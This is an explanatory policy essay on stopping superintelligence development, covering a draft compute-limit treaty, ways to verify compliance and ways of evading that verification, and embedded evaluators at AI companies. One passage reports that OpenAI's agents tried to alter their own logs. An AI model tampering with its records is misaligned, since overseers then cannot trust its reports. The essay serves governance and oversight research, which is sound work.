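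The scientists would depend on the companies for much of their evidence. A developer trains the model, runs most of the tests, and would write the safety case. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint body to set safety standards, so the same companies could write the standards and supply the evidence that they had met them. Outside examiners could correct for this if they had full access to the models and didn't depend on the developers for their income. A levy on all frontier developers, paid to the regulator, could fund the examiners.

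International rivalry could end a ban faster than lobbying could. In an AP-NORC poll, nearly half of Americans said that competing with China on AI was highly important. If intelligence agencies reported that China was six months from superintelligence, a government might decide that the scientific standards it had defended for years were too strict, and public support for lifting the ban could appear within weeks.

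Ending a ban too early is a much harder mistake to correct than ending it too late. A government can lift an overlong ban the following year, but restoring a ban won't help once somebody has built a system that nobody can control. Ending a ban should therefore require stronger evidence than extending it, and governments should set the standard before any company applies to build a superintelligence.

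## An international agreement built on limits to computing power

Governments could limit the chips and training compute that developers need to build a superintelligence, instead of waiting for somebody to recognise one. The most detailed plan is the draft treaty in a report that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. The treaty has fifteen articles, with a commentary that compares them with older treaties, mostly on nuclear and chemical weapons. They published a shorter version of the report, without the treaty text, in conference proceedings in July 2026.

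### What the draft would limit

The rule for a training run would depend on how many operations it used:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The main limit is a tenth of the one in the Sanders-Casar pause. It is low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and too high a limit could be disastrous. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the proposed limit. People could keep using these models, many of which anyone can download, but the agreement would prohibit improving them with a large amount of further training.

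For a run in the monitored range, the developer would hand over the training code, all the data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list, and the treaty's technical staff could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. They could also grant exceptions, even above 10²⁴, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

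The draft limits chips as well as training. Any group of chips with more computing speed than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models, though some would have to move the chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and governments could cap how many the industry made each year.

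### Why the draft limits inputs

The authors would rather limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas an inspector can calculate a training run's compute in advance. The chips also come from few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes this narrow supply chain as a major source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain AI.

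The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But inspectors would seldom have to apply this definition, because the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. This makes the treaty easier to enforce, but it also makes some harmless projects grave offences. For example, if a university trained a weather model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations without an exception, the project would count as an attempt to build a superintelligence.

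### What sixteen chips can do

The limits on chips and on training are meant to fit together. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that sixteen of them run at half their top speed, which is 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second:

- 10²² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) is about 1.25 million seconds, or two weeks.
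- 10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) is about 125 million seconds, or four years.

Scher and colleagues give times half as long, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume training uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. The draft counts each 8-bit operation as a full operation, so their times are right for anyone who trains that way. At either speed, the owner of an undeclared cluster could break the monitoring rule within days but would need years to break the main limit.

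The limit on further training of older models is much easier to break. At the same speeds, sixteen H100s reach 10²³ operations in about ten weeks with 8-bit numbers, or five months with 16-bit ones. Someone could therefore download a powerful model and train it past the limit without having to disclose the chips to any inspector. The authors consider it feasible to prevent large modifications of published models, but their chip rule does little to stop modifications made this way.

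Ten clusters of sixteen chips, each in its own building, could together reach even 10²⁴ operations in about ten weeks if somebody found an efficient way to train a model across slow connections. Linking them would be illegal, but inspectors would have no declared site to visit. The draft therefore also restricts research on training methods that would work outside monitored facilities.

A government that expelled the inspectors could go much faster. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can reach 10²⁴ operations in under three hours and about 2.6 × 10²⁶ in a month. The authors considered having governments destroy the chips and the factories that make them, which a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided to keep the chips so that people could continue using today's AI, and to rely on other countries to notice a violation and act quickly.

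### How better methods erode the limit

A model trained today with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the limit of 10²⁴ by a factor of 20. If the compute needed for the same ability keeps falling threefold a year, an equally capable model will need only 10²⁴ operations in about 2.7 years. A treaty signed today to prevent such a model would then allow it, subject to inspection.

Some recent estimates of this rate are higher. Chan and colleagues' 4.5-month doubling of software efficiency is a little over sixfold a year. The team that drafted the treaty, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested a far higher rate for matching the abilities of existing models in its December 2025 post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

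| Yearly fall in the compute needed | 10²⁴ matches today's 2 × 10²⁵ after | 10²² matches today's 10²⁴ after |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 6.3-fold | 1.6 years | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | 0.7 years | 1.1 years |

The last column shows a more serious problem for the treaty, because a developer can use 10²² operations without telling anyone. Once that is enough to train a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today, anyone with sixteen H100s could legally train one in a week or two. The three rates measure slightly different things, and the highest is only a possibility, but even at the lowest rate the limits would not stay effective for long.

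Governments could keep lowering the limits on computing power. The head of the treaty's technical body could tighten a limit immediately for 30 days, but keeping the change longer would require approval from both the United States and China. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the main limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ operations after five years to remain as strict as it was at the start. That is below the draft's original threshold for monitoring. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary home computers. The authors doubt that such monitoring would be possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

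### Restricting research

All the rates in the table rest on the assumption that researchers remain free to look for better methods. The draft agreement's most contentious feature is that it would stop much of that work. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no way to prevent superintelligence without it.

Besides steady progress, single discoveries can bring sudden gains. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A similar discovery could make the limits obsolete with little warning. Somebody might also find a completely different approach to AI that needs few special chips, which would make monitoring data centres almost useless.

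The draft restricts better ways of training general-purpose models, methods of training outside monitored sites, and advances in designing and manufacturing AI chips. It covers chips because cheaper and more efficient ones are easier to hide. If computing power per dollar keeps growing by 50% a year, the $500,000 cluster will cost about $150,000 after three years. Some phone chips use the same manufacturing processes, so the chip restrictions could slow progress well outside AI.

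A research division within the treaty's technical body would sort restricted work into two classes. Scientists could continue *controlled* research under monitoring, but governments would have to forbid anyone from conducting, funding, teaching or publishing *banned* research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

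Researchers can't always know beforehand which side of this line their work will fall on. A hospital team might, for example, find a way to train a diagnostic model on a tenth as many scans. This is useful medical research if the method works only on scans, but if it also lets a language model learn from a tenth as much text, it is the kind of discovery the treaty is meant to prevent. The team may learn this only by testing the method. The draft provides a secure system for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries. The team would presumably have to keep its method secret, even from other hospitals that could use it.

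The paper estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building frontier models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The restrictions could therefore affect the work of far more people than those few hundred.

Governments have restricted research before, and the commentary gives several examples:

- The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about designing nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen.
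- The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets American agencies forbid inventors to publish or even use their own inventions. Agencies have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography.
- At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines that prohibited some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.
- From 1994, an international centre kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects so that they wouldn't sell their skills.

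Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show only that such measures are politically possible, not that they would work for AI. The nuclear example is the strictest but fits AI poorly. In 1946 the American government ran the country's weapons research, whereas private companies and universities around the world already know how to train large models. It is also uncertain whether the 1946 rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing a more efficient training method would probably be harder to defend, because most people who used the method would be doing something harmless.

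The biologists at Asilomar are a more encouraging example, since they accepted limits on their own work although no law required it. But they gave up particular experiments and could carry on with the rest of genetics, while AI researchers would have to give up much of what they currently consider progress.

### When AI does the research

The draft also depends on an assumption that has become less plausible. It lets people run existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to creating superintelligence. A year later, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development.

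If the treaty took effect now, a company could use AI agents on legally declared chips to look for better training methods. That would be banned research, but the chips would only be running an existing model, which the treaty allows. To catch the company, inspectors would have to know what the agents were working on. The authors foresaw the problem and wrote that it would require more invasive controls on inference. In a talk on the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledges that harmless AI activities are difficult to distinguish from dangerous ones.

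Limiting training is therefore no longer enough. Governments would also have to monitor what the most capable existing models do, or stop people from running some of them.

### Who would decide

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which would govern the treaty by consensus. Each could also veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries could join the treaty, but they could only recommend changes unless the Council later admitted them as members. The paper defends this arrangement as realistic because most frontier AI development takes place in the two countries. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

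Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would be unlikely to accept it as a signatory. One proposal is to copy the arrangement used for Taiwan's nuclear sites. Taiwan doesn't belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect those sites under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

Requiring consensus creates a serious weakness. A country that suspected a secret laboratory could request a challenge inspection at short notice, but the whole Council would have to approve it. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. They are the two countries most able to cheat, and each would have to rely largely on its own intelligence services to find out whether the other was doing so.

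The treaty has no expiry date and sets no conditions for lifting the ban. The accompanying report suggests that governments might wait until researchers have a record of solving alignment problems for years, there is an established consensus on methods, strong controls on misuse are in place, and there is a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. These conditions are more concrete than those in the Statement on Superintelligence, but they would not be binding. The Council would only have to hold a review conference every three years.

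Enforcement would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities, including those of countries that never signed, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack afterwards. Since it decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

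### Introducing the treaty in stages

No government is ready to sign such a treaty, so Scher and colleagues outline a gradual path towards it. They describe it as an illustration rather than a recommendation:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI.
2. They set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports once a year, and tell each other before starting major training runs.
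3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time it provides to work on controlling superintelligence and on its social effects.
6. The world puts their solutions into practice and develops superintelligence safely.

Once the treaty was in force, governments would register the largest clusters first. They would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those of more than 1,000 by the tenth day and those of more than 100 by the hundredth, while the smallest might take two years. But the treaty allows 120 days to find and register every covered cluster, so governments that followed the proposed timetable would miss the deadline.

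Gradual steps are more realistic politically, but they give training methods time to improve. If the first three stages took two years, and methods improved even threefold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much on the day the treaty took effect as one of 9 × 10²⁴ would today. The negotiators would have to agree on a limit that adjusted automatically, or renegotiate the limit, the most difficult number in the text, just before signing.

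### Other proposals to limit compute

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier proposal, also starts with a limit of 10²⁴ operations. It requires regulation from 10²¹, a tenth of the later draft's threshold for monitoring. Developers above 10²¹ operations would have to follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments, rather than wait for American and Chinese inspectors to approve each run.

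ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* proposes three phases. Governments would first impose a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, then build international cooperation, and finally develop transformative AI safely. Companies and governments could plan around a fixed period more easily than around the indefinite ban in the treaty by Scher and colleagues. But a fixed moratorium could end before anyone knew how to control a superintelligence.

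Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed national and international limits on the computing power used to train and run AI models, with security features in the hardware to verify compliance (Aguirre, 2023). He later developed the idea in a longer essay, *Keep the Future Human*. Companies could still make specialised tools and general-purpose AI below the limits. Limiting how fast a model can run would help with the problem of AI systems that do AI research, because a company could not simply give an approved model a hundred times more computing power.

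Aguirre also counts compute more strictly than the treaty by Scher and colleagues. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations to have an old model write and mark practice problems, then 9 × 10²³ to train a new model on them. The treaty defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's weights, so only the second figure would seem to count, and the run would be under the limit. Aguirre would add the two figures, because he includes the compute used to produce AI-written training data unless a person has significantly changed the data. His method closes a large loophole, but inspectors would have to trace where the data came from, possibly through several generations of models. Under the treaty, inspectors would see the training data and could refuse to approve the run, but they would have to use their judgment rather than apply a clear limit.

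His hardware would also let a regulator license a small amount of computing at a time and stop a model by not renewing the licence. Under the treaty, the technical body would develop similar features later, and human inspectors would do much of the checking until then.

### The costs

Scher and colleagues acknowledge their plan's drawbacks. The world would forgo some benefits of more capable AI, and the United States would lose its lead. Industry and financial markets would suffer, inspectors might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to monitor computing and researchers.

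They respond to the last point that carrying on as now is a greater threat to freedom, because whoever first builds an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. They think that one to ten people could end up controlling it. However, this argument assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence that obeys, which they do not expect with present methods, whereas the new surveillance powers would exist from the day the treaty took effect.

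Whether a treaty is worth its drawbacks depends mainly on how dangerous it would be to go without one. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, and almost any economic loss would be worth accepting to prevent it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% might still favour a treaty, but would probably want a higher limit on training and fewer restrictions on research.

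The paper's list of costs leaves out the risk of war. Its draft agreement would allow a member to bomb a data centre in a country that never signed, if that member judged the evidence credible and the attack necessary. The other members would have promised not to retaliate, but the country under attack would have made no such promise, and it might have nuclear weapons.

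## Whether compliance could be verified

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, opposes a deal with China to slow AI because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Whether he is right depends on what the deal forbids. A ban on superintelligence would be the easiest to verify, as long as building it takes tens of thousands of chips that somebody has to buy, house and power. A rule against self-replication would be harder to verify, because inspectors could check a company's precautions but not what people do with models they have already downloaded. A ban on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest, because much of it consists of small experiments and code changes that look like a company's permitted work.

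### What an inspector has to establish

Verification starts with declarations, in which developers or governments report what chips they have and what they use them for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the checking that follows into four questions:

1. Did the declared models and their outputs come from the training and the computers that the developer claims?
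2. Do the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require?
3. Do the declared activities account for all the work that known data centres do?
4. Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips?

The second question depends on tests that are still unreliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test beyond the setting in which it took place. So if a law forbids a level of ability, an inspector could have access to a model and still not know whether it is legal. The third and fourth questions concern computing power, which is easier to measure.

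A cheater has to get past only one of these checks. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of false records but only 30% of hidden data centres. A government that wants to cheat would build a hidden data centre, with a 30% chance of getting caught, however good the inspectors are at reading records.

Baker and colleagues identify six sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself. The last three rely on people and could start with little preparation, but the hardware methods need much more research.

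### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) starts with locating AI chips, then covers checking that nobody is using the known ones for a large training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that the industry has produced 20.2 million AI chips and that investigators can use records to trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

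How much a million chips matters depends on how many a forbidden training run would need. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 7.9 × 10²¹ in six months. Dividing the number of operations in a training run by this second figure gives the number of chips needed to finish it in six months. Each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, and cost about $31,000 in 2025.

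| Six-month training run | H100 chips | Power | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 130 | 0.2 megawatts | $4 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,300 | 2 megawatts | $40 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 63,000 | 90 megawatts | $2 billion |

Ninety megawatts is about what 70,000 American homes use. A site that large needs a major grid connection, and its cooling equipment is visible from the air. But a two-megawatt site would fit in an ordinary industrial building, and the smallest run in the table would use less electricity than a large supermarket. Inspectors would have to find these smaller operations through purchase records or people who know about them.

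The Sanders-Casar pause would begin at the middle row, and the treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid any run larger than the one in the top row, so both limits are much lower than the scale at which power use reveals a project. A million missing chips, if each matched an H100, would be enough for about 16 of the largest runs or nearly 800 of those in the middle row.

Training more slowly also makes a project harder to find. If the developer of the largest run took two years instead of six months, it would need only 16,000 chips and 22 megawatts. If it spread those chips over ten buildings, each site would look like the one in the middle row, but the developer would have to train over slower connections. Newer chips do more work per watt, which also makes cheating harder to detect.

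*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hiding the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but that nobody could rule it out with full confidence. Sacks is therefore too pessimistic about the largest projects, though he may well be right about a cluster of a thousand chips.

Whistleblowers are most useful for detecting large projects, because more people know about them. If each person who knows about a project has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64% with 50 people but only 10% with five. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, though their effect depends on how many accomplices a cheater needs and how loyal they are. In a country that punishes informers severely, each person's chance of reporting could be close to zero.

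Intelligence agencies could fill some of the gaps, and Scher and colleagues propose combining their findings with supply records, mandatory reports and power monitoring. But an agency that discovers a secret site may not be able to prove to other governments that the site exists without exposing its source.

### Telling training from inference

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to determine what its operator is using the chips for, because the operator can use the same chips to answer customers' questions and to train a forbidden model on the same day.

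During ordinary training, thousands of chips process a batch of data together, exchange their results, and start on the next batch, so the site's power use rises and falls at regular intervals. During inference, chips start and finish answering questions all the time, so power use has no regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models both mathematically. In its model, inference causes more power fluctuation overall, but the regular pattern of training stands out about ten times as clearly. Further training of an existing model produces a slower cycle with deeper drops in power.

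*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from the electricity supply of one Nvidia H200. Working on a single chip is an early step, since a data centre runs many jobs at once. The operator could also stagger the chips or add meaningless work to obscure the pattern of electricity use, though this would waste some computing.

Even a meter accurate to 1% could miss the work of 630 chips at a site with 63,000. In six months, those chips could perform 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the treaty's main limit.

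Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference, because the model spends much of its training attempting tasks, and each attempt is inference. If attempts take up 90% of the computing in a run on 63,000 chips, about 57,000 chips would appear to be serving customers and about 6,000 would be adjusting weights. The developer might put those 6,000 in a different building.

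Inspectors would then need to look at the work itself. One check uses a fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from the weights file. If any weight changes, so does the code. A company that only serves a finished model can show the same fingerprint for months, but reinforcement learning keeps changing the weights. Inspectors could also check whether the model's outputs go to customers, as in a commercial service, or to a scoring program, as in a reinforcement learning run.

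A company could get around the first check by leaving the weights unchanged while it saved millions of scored attempts, then training on them later in one short run. Inspectors would therefore have to track the data that models generate as well as the training runs that use it.

Inspectors could also check a developer's declaration by repeating some of the work. The developer would hand over its code, data and saved versions of the model, and the inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts on computers they trust. If the results match, the declaration is probably true. Repeating 1% of the largest run would take 630 chips for six months, or about $20 million of hardware. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers still need ways to detect code and data designed to fool such a test. Inference is also difficult to check this way because the same model may not give exactly the same answer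 to the same input twice.

### Chips that report on themselves

Verification would be much easier if each chip kept a reliable record of its work. Some of the necessary features are already common. *Secure boot* prevents a chip from starting unless its basic software carries a valid signature. *Confidential Computing* encrypts the data a chip is working on and can provide a signed record of the software the chip is running. In principle, inspectors could use signed records from these features to check a training run without seeing the model or its data.

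Chipmakers designed such features mainly to protect a chip's owner from outsiders, but under a treaty the owner is the party that might cheat, and it has the chip in its own building. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) mentions methods a government might use to defeat them, including physically extracting a chip's secret keys and using lasers to flip individual bits. China would also have to trust that an American chip had no backdoor.

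Baker and colleagues say verification still lacks security designs that outsiders have thoroughly examined, the adoption of those designs in leading chips, and a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its design. Owners might have to replace older chips that can't meet the standard. Replacing even a million of them at the price of an H100 would cost about $31 billion. Chipmakers also take years to design and produce each new generation.

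Devices outside the chip would cover existing hardware sooner than mechanisms built into chips. The two sides could jointly examine a device that reads the traffic between chips, then seal it and the servers in cases that show any tampering. But in July 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that cheaters could get around both kinds of technology until research had advanced substantially.

The position had not changed fundamentally by late 2026. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, wrote that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need further research and testing. The human inspectors in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues could start sooner, but each country would have to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

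### Checking that systems cannot copy themselves

A ban on unauthorised copying is easier to check inside a company than outside one. Inspectors could check which accounts have permission to read the weights, then try to read them from an account without permission. They could also compare the company's list of running copies with its hardware. If each copy of a model needs eight chips and 10,000 chips are running it, there should be 1,250 copies. If the records show only 1,000, the company would need to explain the other 250.

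A limit on how fast data can leave a research cluster provides another check. At 10 megabits a second, a one-terabyte weights file would take more than nine days to transfer, giving staff time to notice. Inspectors can measure the connection's speed without knowing anything about the model. The limit would be harder to impose on a cluster that sends answers to millions of customers.

None of these verification methods work for open-weight models. A copy small enough to run on one chip uses about as much electricity as a household appliance, and its owner may live anywhere. Cloud companies could look for suspicious customers, but no inspector could confirm that a widely available model was not spreading.

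### Looking for recursive self-improvement inside a company

Baker and colleagues limit their verification methods to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and warn that small violations may be impossible to distinguish from measurement errors. Research agents can test a training idea on a few chips in an afternoon, so an inspector enforcing a ban on recursive self-improvement would need access to the company's internal work.

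AI Frontiers proposes *whole-lab inspection*, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question staff and read code, internal messages and records of computer use, but could not change anything. AI Frontiers points out that companies already save records of their experiments, and says that most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI to search this material.

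The most useful records for enforcing a ban would probably be:

- **Computing budgets by purpose.** The company would report how much computing it used for customers, for safety work and for research on better models. A sudden growth in internal inference could mean that more AI agents were doing research.
- **Records of each run.** These would show which account started a training run, who approved it, and how long an agent had worked before a person intervened.
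- **Permissions.** Inspectors could confirm that agents are unable to start training runs or release new models by themselves.

The budgets only work if companies label their experiments honestly, because the same experiment could count as safety testing or capabilities research. AI Frontiers proposes that inspectors first examine the jobs that use the most computing. This is a sensible way to find large training runs, but better methods often come from small ones. If 20 jobs used 80% of a company's computing and 5,000 small experiments used the rest, inspectors who examined only the 20 jobs would miss almost all of the ideas being tested.

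The records also have to be protected from tampering by the agents they describe, since OpenAI's agents tried to alter theirs in July. Even perfect records would not show whether the manager who approved a design understood it.

AI Frontiers calls its method "completely feasible" without new technology, which may be true for large or openly autonomous projects. An inspector who reads internal messages and talks to engineers would almost certainly notice a thousand agents designing the next model. But the method covers only companies that inspectors know about, and a government could move its prohibited research to a small office elsewhere.

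Inspections would also expose trade secrets. AI Frontiers replies that secrets already leak through departing employees, publications and espionage, so inspections would make little difference. That seems to understate the risk. An inspector who reads a laboratory's research may learn a method that halves the cost of training, while counting warheads doesn't teach anyone how to build a better one. Enforcing a ban on recursive self-improvement could therefore spread knowledge that makes the ban easier to break.

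### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have begun to admit outsiders voluntarily, but only to assess risks. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to embed independent evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would do so. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes Amodei's proposal as the first part of a plan that continues with coordination among companies in democratic countries and then worldwide.

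Until then, outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. They would be no better at catching recursive self-improvement, since a company can use a model for research long before releasing it.

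More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Hinton and Russell, set out what credible access would require in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026):

1. Evaluators should be independent, with full control over what they write, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Companies should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements.
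3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. The company may remove sensitive details, but only for a limited time and for specific reasons such as security or privacy.
4. Companies should not be able to punish evaluators for unwelcome findings by suing them or cutting off their money.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior staff who do comparable work, including private conversations with employees.

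OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The company will let them see partly trained models, source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI does well on the second condition because four organisations are looking at different problems.

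The agreements fall short on the fifth. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who haven't been approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

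The evaluators also face limits on what they can publish. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which is a useful protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models that matter most for recursive self-improvement.

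The main problem for a ban is that enforcing it would be a different job from the evaluators' work at OpenAI. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo will have six people there for four months to examine whether models might secretly work against the company, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Someone enforcing a ban would need to stay all year and choose which projects to examine, and the company couldn't be free to end the arrangement after an unwelcome report.

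Outsiders depend on insiders to tell them where to look, and OpenAI's recent firing of three employees who worked on safety may discourage insiders from doing so. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, was the company's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He now calls Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to drop.

The White House Accord also commits the companies that signed it to an outside auditor or evaluator, but it is voluntary. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the effort "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore them when making decisions.

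Suitable evaluators are also scarce. Placing six at each of ten companies would require only 60 people, whom governments could easily afford. But METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite having the money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. The people best able to recognise forbidden research are often those AI companies most want to employ.

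### Ideas that leave almost no trace

A better training method may be only a few lines on a whiteboard at first and a page of code when finished. Its inventor can delete the code and still remember the idea. No sensor could detect such research, so a treaty restricting it would depend on informers, interviews and researchers' willingness to obey.

Limits on computing power still help, because an idea has to work at full scale before it produces a dangerous model. But secret research can make the full-scale run easier to hide. If a team found methods that cut the computing for the largest run in the table by a factor of 50, the run would need 1,300 chips and 2 megawatts instead of 63,000 chips and 90 megawatts. Inspectors would probably miss a project that small, though they could probably have found the original.

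At the long-run rate of a threefold gain each year, a fiftyfold improvement takes about three and a half years. A small secret team working without published research might take longer, but one with thousands of capable AI agents might not. Governments would therefore have to set computing limits well below the level they considered dangerous, to allow for ideas they hadn't heard of. They would have to guess how far below, because inspectors cannot measure secret progress.

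### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Nuclear inspections are the most encouraging precedent. Countries declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and check that nothing is missing. Like enriched uranium, AI chips have few producers, and a dangerous project needs a lot of them. But turning reactor fuel into bomb material takes time and special equipment, while the owner of a data centre can switch from permitted to forbidden work in minutes. Inspectors can also find particles from uranium processing years later, but a deleted training run leaves no comparable trace on a chip.

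AI Frontiers cites the American and Russian inspectors who for decades counted missiles and warheads at each other's bases. Their visits show that rivals can accept intrusive checks, but also that such checks can easily end. The inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and had not resumed when the last treaty that provided for them expired in February 2026.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a problem closer to AI's, because a factory that makes pesticides may be able to make nerve agents. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects such factories. Members can also demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, though none ever has. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that the OPCW and the nuclear agency also support members' peaceful work, which gives countries a reason to join. An AI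 agreement could likewise offer access to safe applications.

Research on algorithms is most like biology, which relies heavily on knowledge and where a small laboratory can do forbidden work with ordinary equipment. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no verification system. Negotiators spent years on one, but in 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheaters and expose commercial and defence secrets. Critics of inspections at AI companies make the same two objections.

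The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions but learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. A secret team looking for better ways to train AI might need only a few dozen people, so it would have far fewer potential defectors.

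## A ban compared with pacing, licensing and carrying on

People who accept that superintelligence would be dangerous can still oppose a ban on it. They may expect the ban to fail or to cause harm itself, or they may think a milder rule would achieve as much with fewer drawbacks.

### If one country stops alone

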